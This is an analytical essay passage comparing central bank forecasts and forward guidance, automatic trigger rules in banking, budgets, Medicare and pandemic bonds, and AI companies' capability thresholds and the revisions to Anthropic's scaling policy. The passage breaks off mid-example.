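In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed how a published forecast could do harm even if it contained real information. In their model, people want to estimate something correctly, but they also want to match what everyone else does, as traders do when they guess what other traders will pay. Everyone sees the public forecast, so it is a better guide to what others will do than a private estimate is. People therefore give it more weight than its accuracy justifies and neglect their own information.

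Suppose each trader's private estimate has an average squared error of 1, and that traders put three quarters of their effort into matching one another and one quarter into being right. The errors in their private estimates are independent. The model then gives these results:

| Average squared error of the public forecast | Weight traders give it | Average squared error of their actions |
|---|---|---|
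| No public forecast | 0% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 29% | 1.33 |
| 2 | 67% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.68 |

The forecast with an error of 10 should get a weight of only 9%. Traders give it 29% because they expect others to follow it, and they end up further from the truth than if nobody had published it. In this model, society gains nothing when a trader succeeds in matching the others, so no benefit offsets the loss of accuracy.

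Svensson argued in a 2006 comment that the paper favoured openness, although many readers had taken it as an argument for central bank secrecy. In the example, improving the public forecast does harm only while its squared error is more than eight times that of a private estimate, and publishing it is better than withholding it once its squared error is less than twice the private estimate's. If the two are equally accurate, publishing is better however much people want to match one another. Svensson thought the harmful case very unlikely because central banks employ large teams of forecasters and study far more data than most investors do.

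The evidence from the dot plot partly supports both sides. CaixaBank cites a 2026 Fed study by Eric Engstrom suggesting that the dots contain useful information and can make forecasts more accurate on average, but that people may keep relying on them after new events have made them outdated.

An AI company's forecast for its next model, based on internal tests, easily meets Svensson's condition. Its forecast for 2032 may not, since outsiders might be about as good at guessing that far ahead. If outsiders all copied a famous company's date, a government that surveyed them would mistake one opinion for many. The company could reduce this risk by publishing its test results along with the date, so that others could make their own estimates.

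### The inflation that forecasters missed

In May 2021, the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at about 2.5% at the end of the year. Inflation was 5.4% that December and reached 11.1% in October 2022. In March 2021, Fed officials' median projection was that interest rates would stay near zero until the end of 2023. By then they were above 5%. Fed officials called the inflation "transitory" for most of 2021. According to Money and Banking's *The Fed's five task forces*, the Fed's published projections lagged inflation.

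Guidance probably slowed the Fed's response to inflation. In September 2020, the Fed said it would keep rates near zero until the labour market reached full employment and inflation was at 2% and on course to exceed it for some time. It also planned to finish buying bonds before it raised rates, and it was still buying them in early 2022, when consumer price inflation was above 7%. But central banks with looser guidance also failed to foresee the inflation, and the Bank of England first raised rates only three months before the Fed did. Bad forecasts therefore seem to have contributed more to the delay than promises did, although the promises made the forecasts harder to abandon.

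Australia's central bank suffered most from its guidance. It had said repeatedly that it did not expect the conditions for a rate rise to be met until 2024 at the earliest. The bank always attached conditions to the date, but borrowers remembered only the date, and many people took out mortgages on that basis. After the bank raised rates in May 2022, its governor, Philip Lowe, apologised to people who had acted on what it said. In 2023 the government chose not to reappoint him.

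The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, to review its forecasting. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), Bernanke found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other central banks had made similar errors. He was more critical of how the Bank produced its forecasts. Its software was out of date, its main model had serious shortcomings, and staff tended to make small adjustments to the previous forecast instead of asking whether its assumptions still held.

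Bernanke recommended dropping the fan charts, which he thought had weak foundations and gave the public little information. A fan chart shows how wrong the forecast might be but not why, so it doesn't help people prepare for a particular surprise. He wanted the Bank to publish scenarios instead, showing, for example, what would happen to inflation and interest rates if energy prices jumped or workers demanded larger pay rises. He left open whether the Bank should publish its own rate path.

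The Bank promised to act on all 12 recommendations. It began to invest in better data and models, gave its central forecast less prominence and published scenarios with numbers. In November 2025, it began to include a short, named statement by each policymaker in the minutes. A scenario can be useful even if it is unlikely, but nobody can score it afterwards unless it has a probability attached. The changes gave the Bank a better way to explain its plans but made it harder to show that its uncertainty was well calibrated.

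### Kevin Warsh's case against guidance

Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair in May 2026, has long argued that policymakers who reveal a forecast can become "prisoners of their own words" (MNI's *Warsh Could Reshape Fed On Rates, Communication*). At his confirmation hearing in April, he told senators that Fed officials are human and "hold on to those forecasts longer than they should" (Pringle, 2026, *Wall Street won't like it*). According to Axios' *How Kevin Warsh wants to rewire Fed communications* (2026), he also thinks guidance leads to policy errors because officials feel unable to adapt when conditions change.

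He acted on this at his first meeting as chair, on 16 and 17 June. The Fed cut its statement from 341 words to 132 and removed any hint about its next move. Warsh also declined to submit a projection, so the dot plot had 18 dots instead of 19 (Saphir). According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee June 16–17, 2026* (2026), most policymakers wanted to drop language that had pointed towards lower rates, and a majority saw advantages in a shorter statement.

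Warsh's second argument resembles Morris and Shin's. He calls market prices probably the most important source of information for central bankers. But the Fed learns nothing new from those prices if investors only repeat what it has told them, as he explains in a passage quoted in the Clark Center's *The Fed’s New Approach*. He expects investors to study the economy for themselves if the Fed gives them less guidance.

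The argument that officials cling to their forecasts is plausible, but the dots are weak evidence for it. They are anonymous, so no official has to defend a particular one in public. Warsh himself joked that his colleagues had filled in their June projections with pencils that had big erasers, and said they did not feel bound by them. They did change their minds that summer. In June, nine of the 18 expected to need at least one rise by the end of the year, eight expected no change and one wanted a cut. On 16 September, the committee voted unanimously for a rise, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). If the same 12 people voted as in June, at least two of them backed a rise they had not expected to need. (One of the 12 was Warsh, who had no dot, and at most nine of the other 11 could have projected a rise.)

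Most of the objections concern what should replace guidance. David Andolfatto, a former Fed economist, agrees with Warsh that the Fed should drop it but told Rugaber that the Fed needs a contingency plan: "It's not enough to say, trust me". Loretta Mester, a former president of the Cleveland Fed, argues that the Fed has to explain how its policy depends on the economy, because otherwise it can't tell from market prices what investors think about the economy. Those prices would also reflect investors' guesses about what the Fed will do. Money and Banking's *Warsh's communications dilemma* likewise calls for a clearer account of how the Fed responds to new information.

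The June minutes partly meet this demand. Most policymakers thought it would probably be right to hold or eventually lower rates if inflation soon began to fall back towards 2%. Most also thought some increase would probably be needed if inflation stayed high because of demand for AI, the war in the Middle East or tariffs. This is also guidance, but with conditions instead of a date. It doesn't specify how high inflation would have to be, or for how long, to justify an increase.

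When the Clark Center asked a panel of finance professors whether substantially less guidance from the Fed would measurably improve how markets work during Warsh's term, 56% disagreed, 12% agreed and 31% were uncertain, with answers weighted by confidence. The yield on two-year government bonds rose by just over 0.13 percentage points on the day of Warsh's first decision. CaixaBank ranks this among the largest 2.5% of moves at some 140 meetings since 2006 that left rates unchanged. Investors were also surprised by how worried the Fed was about inflation, so the loss of guidance can't explain the whole rise.

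The September rise is early evidence in Warsh's favour. Saphir reported in June that investors saw a strong likelihood of a rise by September. By late July, they had fully priced one in, although the median respondent to a Fed survey still expected no change (Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee July 28–29, 2026* (2026)). Investors may have worked this out from the data, as Warsh hoped, but half of the dots had also shown a rise. Warsh still reads out his colleagues' median projections at press conferences, so how markets would behave without them is not yet known.

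In July, the Fed appointed a task force to review its communications, led by King, the financier Peter Fisher and Arminio Fraga, a former head of Brazil's central bank (Federal Reserve, *Communications*, 2026). Warsh had said he hoped most of the Fed's five new task forces would finish by the end of the year (Derby, *Fed’s Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations*, 2026). The communications group had not reported by the end of October. Mahedy thought Warsh was hedging about what the task forces would produce and when (*Way Too Early Takes on the October FOMC Meeting*, 2026). The Fed announced in October that one of its eight meetings in 2027 would discuss only long-term strategy, with no vote on interest rates and no policy statement expected (Federal Reserve, transcript for 28 October).

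Some outsiders want the task force to move in the opposite direction from Warsh, toward more disclosure. Money and Banking's *The Fed's five task forces* recommends publishing each policymaker's rate path next to that person's forecasts for inflation, unemployment and growth, and naming the policymaker behind each dot. Readers could then see whose view of the economy had proved accurate. Robert Hetzel, formerly of the Richmond Fed, wants the Fed to publish staff forecasts and meeting transcripts sooner (Koroes (2026), in *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*).

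Attaching names to forecasts would give each official a track record, but it might also strengthen Warsh's complaint, because people find it harder to abandon a forecast that everyone knows is theirs. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that Fed policymakers voiced less disagreement with the chair's proposals after they learned in 1993 that transcripts of their meetings would become public. An AI company that published its forecasters' names could expect some of the same caution.

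### Why a central bank can afford to be wrong

Most central bankers keep their jobs after a bad forecast, and even Lowe's successor still publishes forecasts. Legislators judge central bankers mainly on inflation and employment, and fixed terms protect them from dismissal in a bad year. Borrowers don't win damages in court when a central bank misjudges inflation, and no rival central bank can take its customers. A company that publishes a forecast of danger has none of these protections.

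Central banks also get many chances to learn from their forecasts. The Fed publishes projections four times a year, other institutions forecast the same figures, and official statistics later show whose forecast was closest. The Bank of England could base the width of its fan charts on decades of past errors. An AI company has no comparable record for dangerous capabilities, and sometimes the company itself decides whether a threshold has been crossed.

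A central bank can usually change its policy within weeks. The Fed's mistakes in 2021 cost households a great deal, but it could raise rates at its next meeting and again at the one after. A company that publishes a model's weights because it expected the model to be harmless can't take them back. The harm an error can do is therefore a reason for AI companies to forecast more carefully, though it also gives them more to fear from being proved wrong.

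Central banks and AI companies also have different incentives. Central banks may be tempted to mislead, as Stein's model of vague announcements assumes, but their policy works through expectations, so they need investors to believe them every few weeks. An AI company can sell its products whether or not regulators believe its forecasts of danger, and if they do believe one, they may respond with rules the company doesn't want.

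An AI company could easily copy Norway's practice of explaining revisions. Every three months, it could give a regulator its estimate of the probability that a model will cross a given threshold within a year. If the estimate rose from 20% to 35%, the company would state how much of the change came from new test results, how much from faster research and how much from a change in the threshold's definition.

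## Rules with triggers in banking, budgets and disaster aid

Neither the Fed nor the Bank of England had to do anything when unemployment reached the threshold it had announced. Other rules require officials to act when a measurement crosses a threshold, even if they would rather wait. The United States has tried such rules for failing banks, budget deficits and Medicare, the European Union for its members' deficits, and the World Bank for pandemics.

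### Closing banks before their capital is gone

A bank's capital, roughly what it owns minus what it owes, absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the government fund that insures them. In the 1980s, American regulators often let weak banks stay open, hoping they would recover. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) found that regulators failed to improve the bank's capital or correct the underlying problem in about half of the cases.

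Later that year, Congress took away some of the regulators' discretion with prompt corrective action, which sorts banks into five tiers. The table below gives the main levels in 2011. The percentages are capital divided by assets, with riskier assets counted more heavily, except in the last row, which uses total assets.

| Tier | Capital | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | No extra restrictions |
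| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | The bank must submit a plan to rebuild its capital and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | The regulator must take stronger action, such as making the bank sell shares or dismiss managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | The regulator must generally close the bank within 90 days |

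Under the U.S. Code, regulators choose most of these levels, but they cannot set the critical one below 2%. They can put off closing a bank that is critically short of capital only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agrees. They must also explain in writing why another course would be better, and decide again every 90 days. If the bank is still critically short of capital after about nine months, they must close it unless it is recovering and the heads of the regulator and the FDIC both certify that they do not expect it to fail.

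The rule had its first severe test in the financial crisis that began in 2007. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed 569 banks that fell into the bottom three tiers between 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that failed without first falling into those tiers. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the rule had reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish from chance.

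The main weakness was that capital is a late signal, because borrowers usually fall behind on payments well before the bank's accounts show the full loss. At the start of 2008, bad loans and repossessed property made up 4.5% of assets at the banks that later failed, mostly in 2009 and 2010, but only 1.25% at healthy ones. GAO reviewed 252 failed banks and found that regulators had put 82.5% of them on a watch list, typically for 631 days before they failed. But the listing did not oblige anyone to act, and in many cases regulators took no enforcement action or waited until the final days.

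An earlier trigger would have caused more false alarms. GAO built a statistical model that used bad loans, earnings and other signs as well as capital. Its estimates of the chance of failure within a year averaged about 20% for banks that later failed without triggering the rule, and 3% for healthy banks. If a regulator stepped in at every bank with a 20% chance, and the estimates were right, four of every five would have survived anyway. Stepping in may still be worthwhile if it means an extra inspection, but not if it means closing the bank.

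Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank never triggered the rule. At the end of 2022, the main ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets was 12% at Silicon Valley Bank's parent company and 10% at Signature. Both banks failed the following March, costing the insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) attributes the failures to rapid growth, poor risk management and reliance on large uninsured deposits, which customers tend to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. Examiners had raised concerns about both banks' ability to meet withdrawals since 2018. The Fed began an informal enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in July 2022 but had not completed it when the bank failed, and the FDIC acted against Signature one day before it failed.

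Since 2011, GAO has recommended triggers based on other warning signs. FDIC officials replied that the signs that mattered in past crises might not matter in the next one. GAO reports that Congress had not acted on the recommendation as of February 2026.

The loss figures probably understate what the rule achieves, because they cover only banks that failed. FDIC officials told GAO that many banks hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and banks that survive for this reason are not in the comparison. The officials also said that the 90-day deadline gives potential buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which leads to higher bids. Regulators added that the rule helps state officials close banks despite pressure to wait. These are the judgments of people who use the rule.

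### An American deficit limit triggered by a forecast

In 1985, Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act to eliminate the federal deficit by 1991. It set a deficit target for each year, starting at $171.9 billion. Each August, the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which works for Congress, forecast the deficit for the fiscal year starting in October. If the forecast exceeded the target by more than $10 billion (or by any amount in the first year), the president had to make automatic spending cuts, half from defence and half from other programmes. Social Security pensions and many payments to poor people were exempt.

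Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) describes how control of the trigger moved from GAO to OMB. At first, the head of GAO reviewed the two agencies' figures and decided how large the cuts should be. In 1986, the Supreme Court ruled that an official of the legislative branch could not compel the president to act. Congress fixed the law in 1987 by giving the decision to OMB, which meant that the president's own staff made the forecast that determined whether the president had to cut spending. Congress also moved the date for a balanced budget to 1993 and raised the 1988 deficit target from $108 billion to $144 billion.

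In July 1989, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported that OMB was about to forecast a deficit of $99.5 billion for fiscal 1990, below the $110 billion that would trigger cuts. The actual deficit was $221 billion. In January 1990, the administration estimated that its proposed budget for fiscal 1991 would produce a deficit of $61 billion, just under the $64 billion target. CBO estimated $131 billion for the same policies. By October 1990, OMB itself was forecasting $147.3 billion.

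Self-interest does not explain all of this optimism. Most of the gap between the two estimates for 1991 came from technical assumptions, mainly about the cost of rescuing failed banks, which almost everyone had underestimated. CBO had no target to meet, but its early forecasts for fiscal 1990 to 1993 were also far too low. Auerbach (1994), in *The U.S. Fiscal Problem*, calculates that technical errors alone accounted for an average of $132 billion a year. Auerbach also cites better evidence of bias from the budget expert Robert Reischauer, who found that the gap between OMB's projections and CBO's estimates of the same budgets widened after the law passed.

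The law limited the forecast deficit and not the actual one, so it passed every forecasting error on to the budget. Auerbach puts this as an equation:

Actual deficit = target + errors in that year's forecast

If policies just meet a $100 billion deficit target on paper and the forecast proves $60 billion too low, the deficit will be $160 billion. The law did not require further cuts if the outlook worsened later in the year. Politicians could also meet a target without saving anything in the long run, for example by selling government property. By Reischauer's count, half of the law's deficit reduction came from one-time savings of this kind.

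OMB's forecasts did not always avoid the trigger. Keith (2004), in *Budget Sequesters*, records three rounds of automatic cuts under the deficit targets:

| Fiscal year | Target | Cuts first ordered | What happened to them | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $171.9 billion | $11.7 billion | Carried out in full | $221 billion |
| 1988 | $144 billion | $20.0 billion | A budget deal replaced them after two months | $155 billion |
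| 1990 | $100 billion | $16.1 billion | Congress reduced them to $4.55 billion | $221 billion |

In October 1989, Senator Ernest Hollings, one of the sponsors, told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that politicians were using the law "as a shield to hide behind". They could deflect complaints about the real deficit by meeting the law's targets on paper.

His co-sponsor Phil Gramm later said the aim had been to force a compromise by threatening the cuts, never to make them. By that standard, the law had one large success. OMB's October 1990 forecast required $83.4 billion in cuts, about a third of the spending the law could reach. Faced with this, President George H. W. Bush and Congress agreed on tax rises and spending cuts that they expected to save $500 billion over five years. Reischauer (1990), in *Taxes and Spending Under Gramm-Rudman-Hollings*, doubted that any other process could have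 achieved even the law's "modicum of success".

The 1990 deal also replaced the deficit targets. Congress now had to limit annual spending and offset the cost of any new tax cut or benefit, but it no longer had to make up for a weak economy or a bad forecast. The new rules were easier to obey because Congress controlled its own legislation. Even so, the government met many of the limits only by using exceptions, such as labelling spending an emergency. When the budget moved into surplus, Congress lost interest in the rules. In 2000 it cancelled cuts of $6.8 billion and $10.5 billion that they would have required, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act* (2001). Two years later it cancelled all the remaining offsets it owed.

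### Europe's 3% limit

European Union members agreed in the 1990s to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year. A country in the euro that stayed above the limit could be required to hand over a deposit of up to 0.5% of GDP, which would become a fine if the deficit stayed too high. These penalties were not automatic, because the European Commission, the EU's executive, had to recommend each step and the member countries' finance ministers had to vote on it.

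Germany had pushed hardest for the penalties. By 2003, Germany and France were over the limit, and that November the Commission recommended measures that would have brought them closer to a fine. Each could vote on the other's case but not its own. Instead of adopting the measures, the ministers put the proceedings on hold. In 2004, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the ministers did not have to accept the Commission's recommendations but had no power to suspend the procedure in this way. Governments rewrote the rules in 2005 to allow more exceptions and more time.

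A government could also avoid penalties by forecasting that its deficit would soon fall. In *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone* (2013), the economists Jeffrey Frankel and Jesse Schreger compared governments' budget forecasts with the results and found that euro countries were especially optimistic when their deficits were already above 3% of GDP. These governments regularly predicted a rapid improvement that did not come. Optimism was common elsewhere too. In an earlier study of 33 countries, Frankel found that official forecasts of the budget balance were too favourable by an average of 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead.

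Frankel and Schreger also found less bias in countries where an independent public body made budget forecasts. For countries above the limit, such a body reduced the average error in one-year forecasts by more than 2% of GDP. Few euro countries had independent forecasters at the time, and those that did may have been more careful with their budgets anyway, so the true effect could be smaller. Since 2013, euro countries have had to base their budgets on economic forecasts produced or endorsed by an independent body.

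An independent forecaster also needs honest accounts. In early 2009, the Greek government expected that year's deficit to be 3.7% of GDP. In October, a new government revised this to 12.5%, and the final figure was above 15%. Part of the change came from the recession, but Greece had also been reporting false figures for earlier years.

After the debt crisis, the EU made penalties harder to block. Ministers now need a large majority to reject a fine that the Commission recommends, whereas before they needed one to approve it. In the new system's first real test, in 2016, the Commission recommended fines of zero for Spain and Portugal, and ministers agreed.

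### A Medicare warning that Congress could set aside

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, gets part of its money from its own payroll tax and premiums, and much of the rest from general taxes. Under a 2003 law, its trustees must forecast each year whether general taxes will pay for more than 45% of its costs at any time in the next seven years. If they forecast two years in a row that the share will exceed 45%, they issue a "Medicare funding warning". The president must then send Congress a bill in response, and Congress must consider it under a faster procedure.

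The trustees issued their first warning in 2007. President George W. Bush sent Congress a bill in February 2008, and that July the House of Representatives voted to suspend the faster procedure for the rest of its term. In January 2009, the House did the same for its new term. The trustees issued a warning every year until 2013 and resumed in 2018, but most of these warnings have led to no bill.

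Members of Congress had a reasonable objection to the measure. The share of Medicare's costs that comes from general taxes doesn't show whether the programme is efficient or affordable. Congress had designed parts of the programme to rely on general taxes, including a drug benefit created in the same 2003 law. Raising the payroll tax would lower the share without reducing spending. The poorly chosen threshold gave Congress a respectable excuse to ignore the warning, though Congress could have replaced the measure with a better one.

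### Pandemic bonds that paid late

In 2017, the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds to raise emergency money for poor countries. Investors would lose some or all of their money if a serious epidemic broke out. In return, they received high interest, more than 11 percentage points above the market rate on the riskier bonds. With related insurance contracts, the scheme could pay out up to $425 million.

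The conditions were strict. For a coronavirus, at least 12 weeks had to have passed since the outbreak began, and it still had to be growing. At least 250 people had to have died in the poorer countries the scheme covered, with at least 20 deaths in a second country. The World Health Organization (WHO) supplied the numbers, and an outside modelling firm checked them against the contract.

WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The outbreak met the conditions for payment only on 31 March, after more than 36,000 people had died worldwide, and the modelling firm confirmed that the conditions were met on 17 April. The scheme then released $195.84 million to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds paid nothing because too few of the deaths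 were in a second country. The World Bank abandoned plans for a second issue of the bonds.

The delay was partly deliberate. Investors would have demanded more interest for a bond that paid out on the first reports of a new disease, because it would also have paid out for outbreaks that never became pandemics, as most don't. But an epidemic does much of its damage while people wait for certainty. If deaths double every week, they grow about 4,000-fold in 12 weeks.

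### Who measured, who paid and who could stop the rule

| Rule | Who measured what | Automatic? | Cost of triggering it | Who could set it aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing banks | Banks reported their capital and regulators checked it | Largely, at the lowest tier | Owners could lose the bank | Regulators, with written reasons |
| US deficits | OMB forecast the deficit (from 1987) | Yes | Cuts to many programmes | Congress and the president |
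| EU deficits | Governments reported and forecast their own deficits | No | Up to 0.5% of GDP | Finance ministers |
| Medicare | Trustees forecast the share paid from general taxes | No | A bill and a debate | Congress |
| Pandemic bonds | WHO reported deaths and an outside firm applied the conditions | Yes | Investors lost money | Nobody, without the investors' consent |

Forecasts were most biased where bad news would have hurt the forecaster's employer, as with OMB and Europe's finance ministries. The Medicare trustees repeatedly issued unwelcome warnings, even though most of them are senior members of the president's administration. A warning only required the president to propose legislation, which Congress was free to ignore, so the trustees had little reason to avoid issuing one. An independent forecaster is therefore more important when a trigger is more powerful.

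An indicator can be late even when the body measuring it is independent. The pandemic bonds paid late even though WHO had no stake in them. Rule-makers often prefer late indicators because they are hard to dispute. A regulator can more easily defend closing a bank that has no capital left than closing one because a model estimates a 20% chance that it will fail. An AI threshold that applies only after tests have confirmed a dangerous capability could be late for the same reason.

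An indicator that responds late does less harm when all the damage happens at once. After the earthquake in Haiti in January 2010, a Caribbean insurance pool paid the government $7.75 million within 14 days. The payment depended on the earthquake's strength and location, which instruments recorded within hours. Haiti could not influence the measurements, and the insurer had nothing to gain by waiting for more evidence. The sum was tiny compared with the damage, but it arrived when the government needed cash.

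Congress and Europe's finance ministers set aside rules that limited their own choices. The closure rule for banks has lasted since 1991, probably in part because it restricts regulators and bank owners rather than the politicians who could repeal it. Even so, an exception that GAO describes lets the Treasury secretary protect the wider economy by lifting the limits on what a bank rescue may cost, and the secretary did so for two banks that failed in 2023.

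Politicians do sometimes keep an automatic rule that costs the government money. Since 1975, Social Security pensions have risen automatically with an official price index. Congress delayed the 1983 increase by six months but kept the rule. Tens of millions of people receive these pensions and would notice if the increases stopped, whereas few voters would have noticed the end of the Medicare warning.

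The pandemic bonds were the hardest of the five rules to suspend, because they were contracts with investors. The contracts protected poor countries in case the World Bank changed its mind, but they also kept the Bank from releasing the money in February 2020, when its staff could already see the epidemic spreading.

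## Capability thresholds at AI companies since 2023

An AI company can rewrite its own rules, unlike the World Bank with its bonds. Anthropic has revised its safety policy eight times since publishing the first version in September 2023.

### The first if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky developed the idea of these policies with METR in 2023 and explained it in two papers for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024. In one example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure consumers can't easily get that help. The second paper sketched a list of "tripwire" capabilities that could trigger such requirements.

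Anthropic's first policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The company promised to stop training and releasing models if its models reached the next level before the safeguards were ready. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above mostly undefined, because models at those levels were still several generations away.

The policy also depended on a kind of forecast. Anthropic's tests had to leave enough margin that a model that passed would still be safe after a sixfold increase in effective computation. On the policy's history page, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the first year: one round of tests was three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and in one field the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it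 needed more flexible rules. In version 2.0, it asked only for "informal estimates" of how further scaling would affect a model. The less precise requirement seems justified, because nobody knew how to predict the margin with confidence, but it replaced the part of the policy closest to a capability forecast.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the first version, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated the risk "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if the rating was "high" or lower. A revision in April 2025 kept only two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind introduced "critical capability levels" in May 2024, along with early-warning tests meant to detect when a model is approaching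 one.

All three companies allowed for weaker safeguards if their rivals were less careful. Anthropic's exception at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. According to GovAI, version 2.0 widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledges doing so. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

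METR had suggested such clauses from the start, on the condition that a company using one should tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe, which would have made the clause embarrassing to use.

### Safeguards against a danger nobody could confirm

Version 2.0 also now required Anthropic to make the case that a model was far enough from a threshold, or else add the stricter safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make that case for Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons, so it activated its level 3 protections. These include software that screens requests and answers for dangerous content, and limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, which make it harder to steal a model.

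Suppose a company's experts estimate a 5% chance that one model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, a 30% chance for the next model and a 60% chance for the one after. A company that must add safeguards unless the chance is below 10% will add them for the second model, while a company that adds them only when the chance is above 90% won't have done so even for the third.

Anthropic (2026) calls the space between such positions a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but these results did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a longer trial in a laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Nine months after activating level 3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that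 the danger it was guarding against was real.

Anthropic could add safeguards without that evidence, but it couldn't persuade others to follow. In 2023 it had hoped that reaching a threshold would be the moment to ask governments and other companies to act. It found instead that its own uncertainty gave it "a weak external case".

The episode also shows how easily a company can relax a rule just before it has to comply. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated level 3, Anthropic changed the security standard for that level so that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned, sensibly, that amateurs were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a released model than by stealing one, and that few employees would be capable of theft.

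### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of every revision:

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels, with a promise to pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Anthropic must argue that a model is far from each threshold; new threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Research threshold split in two; new threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
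| 2.2 | May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Promise to pause dropped; single research threshold |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Research threshold measures the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board can request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
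| 3.4 | July 2026 | Research threshold revised again; Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |

Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own commitments, which apply regardless of what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the level 3 protections as a commitment. Protection against theft by most foreign governments, which had been part of the undefined level 4, became a recommendation. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI advances.

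Some promises to delay remain, but they are conditional. If Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a model that crosses the research threshold, it will hold back its own until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are weaker. Neither condition is met in a close race against less careful rivals.

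In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, which it grades itself on. One of the first goals was to start ambitious research projects on information security, and the company reported meeting that goal within six weeks.

### Why Anthropic had reason not to declare a threshold crossed

GovAI explains that under Anthropic's old policy, reaching the higher thresholds would have meant very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached them. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewrite of the policy, has said, speaking for himself, that he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities or that its safeguards would be strong enough in time. He didn't think the company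 had made any unreasonable calls, but he wished it were not in that position.

This differs from the chosen ignorance in the economic models, because Anthropic went on testing. The pressure affected how it interpreted the results.

Karnofsky also disclosed that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that, within two years, its models would reach capabilities likely to cross the next thresholds. He saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed thieves by then, except by pausing AI development, potentially for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He thought a pause by Anthropic alone would do little good. The forecast was therefore a reason against the rule, although Karnofsky gave flaws in the original design as his main reason for the rewrite.

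Anthropic first struggled to apply the lower of its two research thresholds, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of its policy. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's first risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because it was small and its questions were too coarse and poorly framed.

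Because Anthropic no longer trusted its ability to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, it had already promised to write a report on sabotage risks for every model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic was therefore already doing much of what the threshold would have required before anyone declared it crossed.

### How much faster is "twice as fast"?

The research threshold that replaced the old pair depends on the pace of AI progress, which is harder to double than it sounds. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power triples each year and algorithms become three times as efficient:

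- Ordinary year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold progress
- Two years' progress in one: 9 × 9 = 81-fold
- Share that must come from algorithms if computing power still only triples: 81 ÷ 3 = 27-fold

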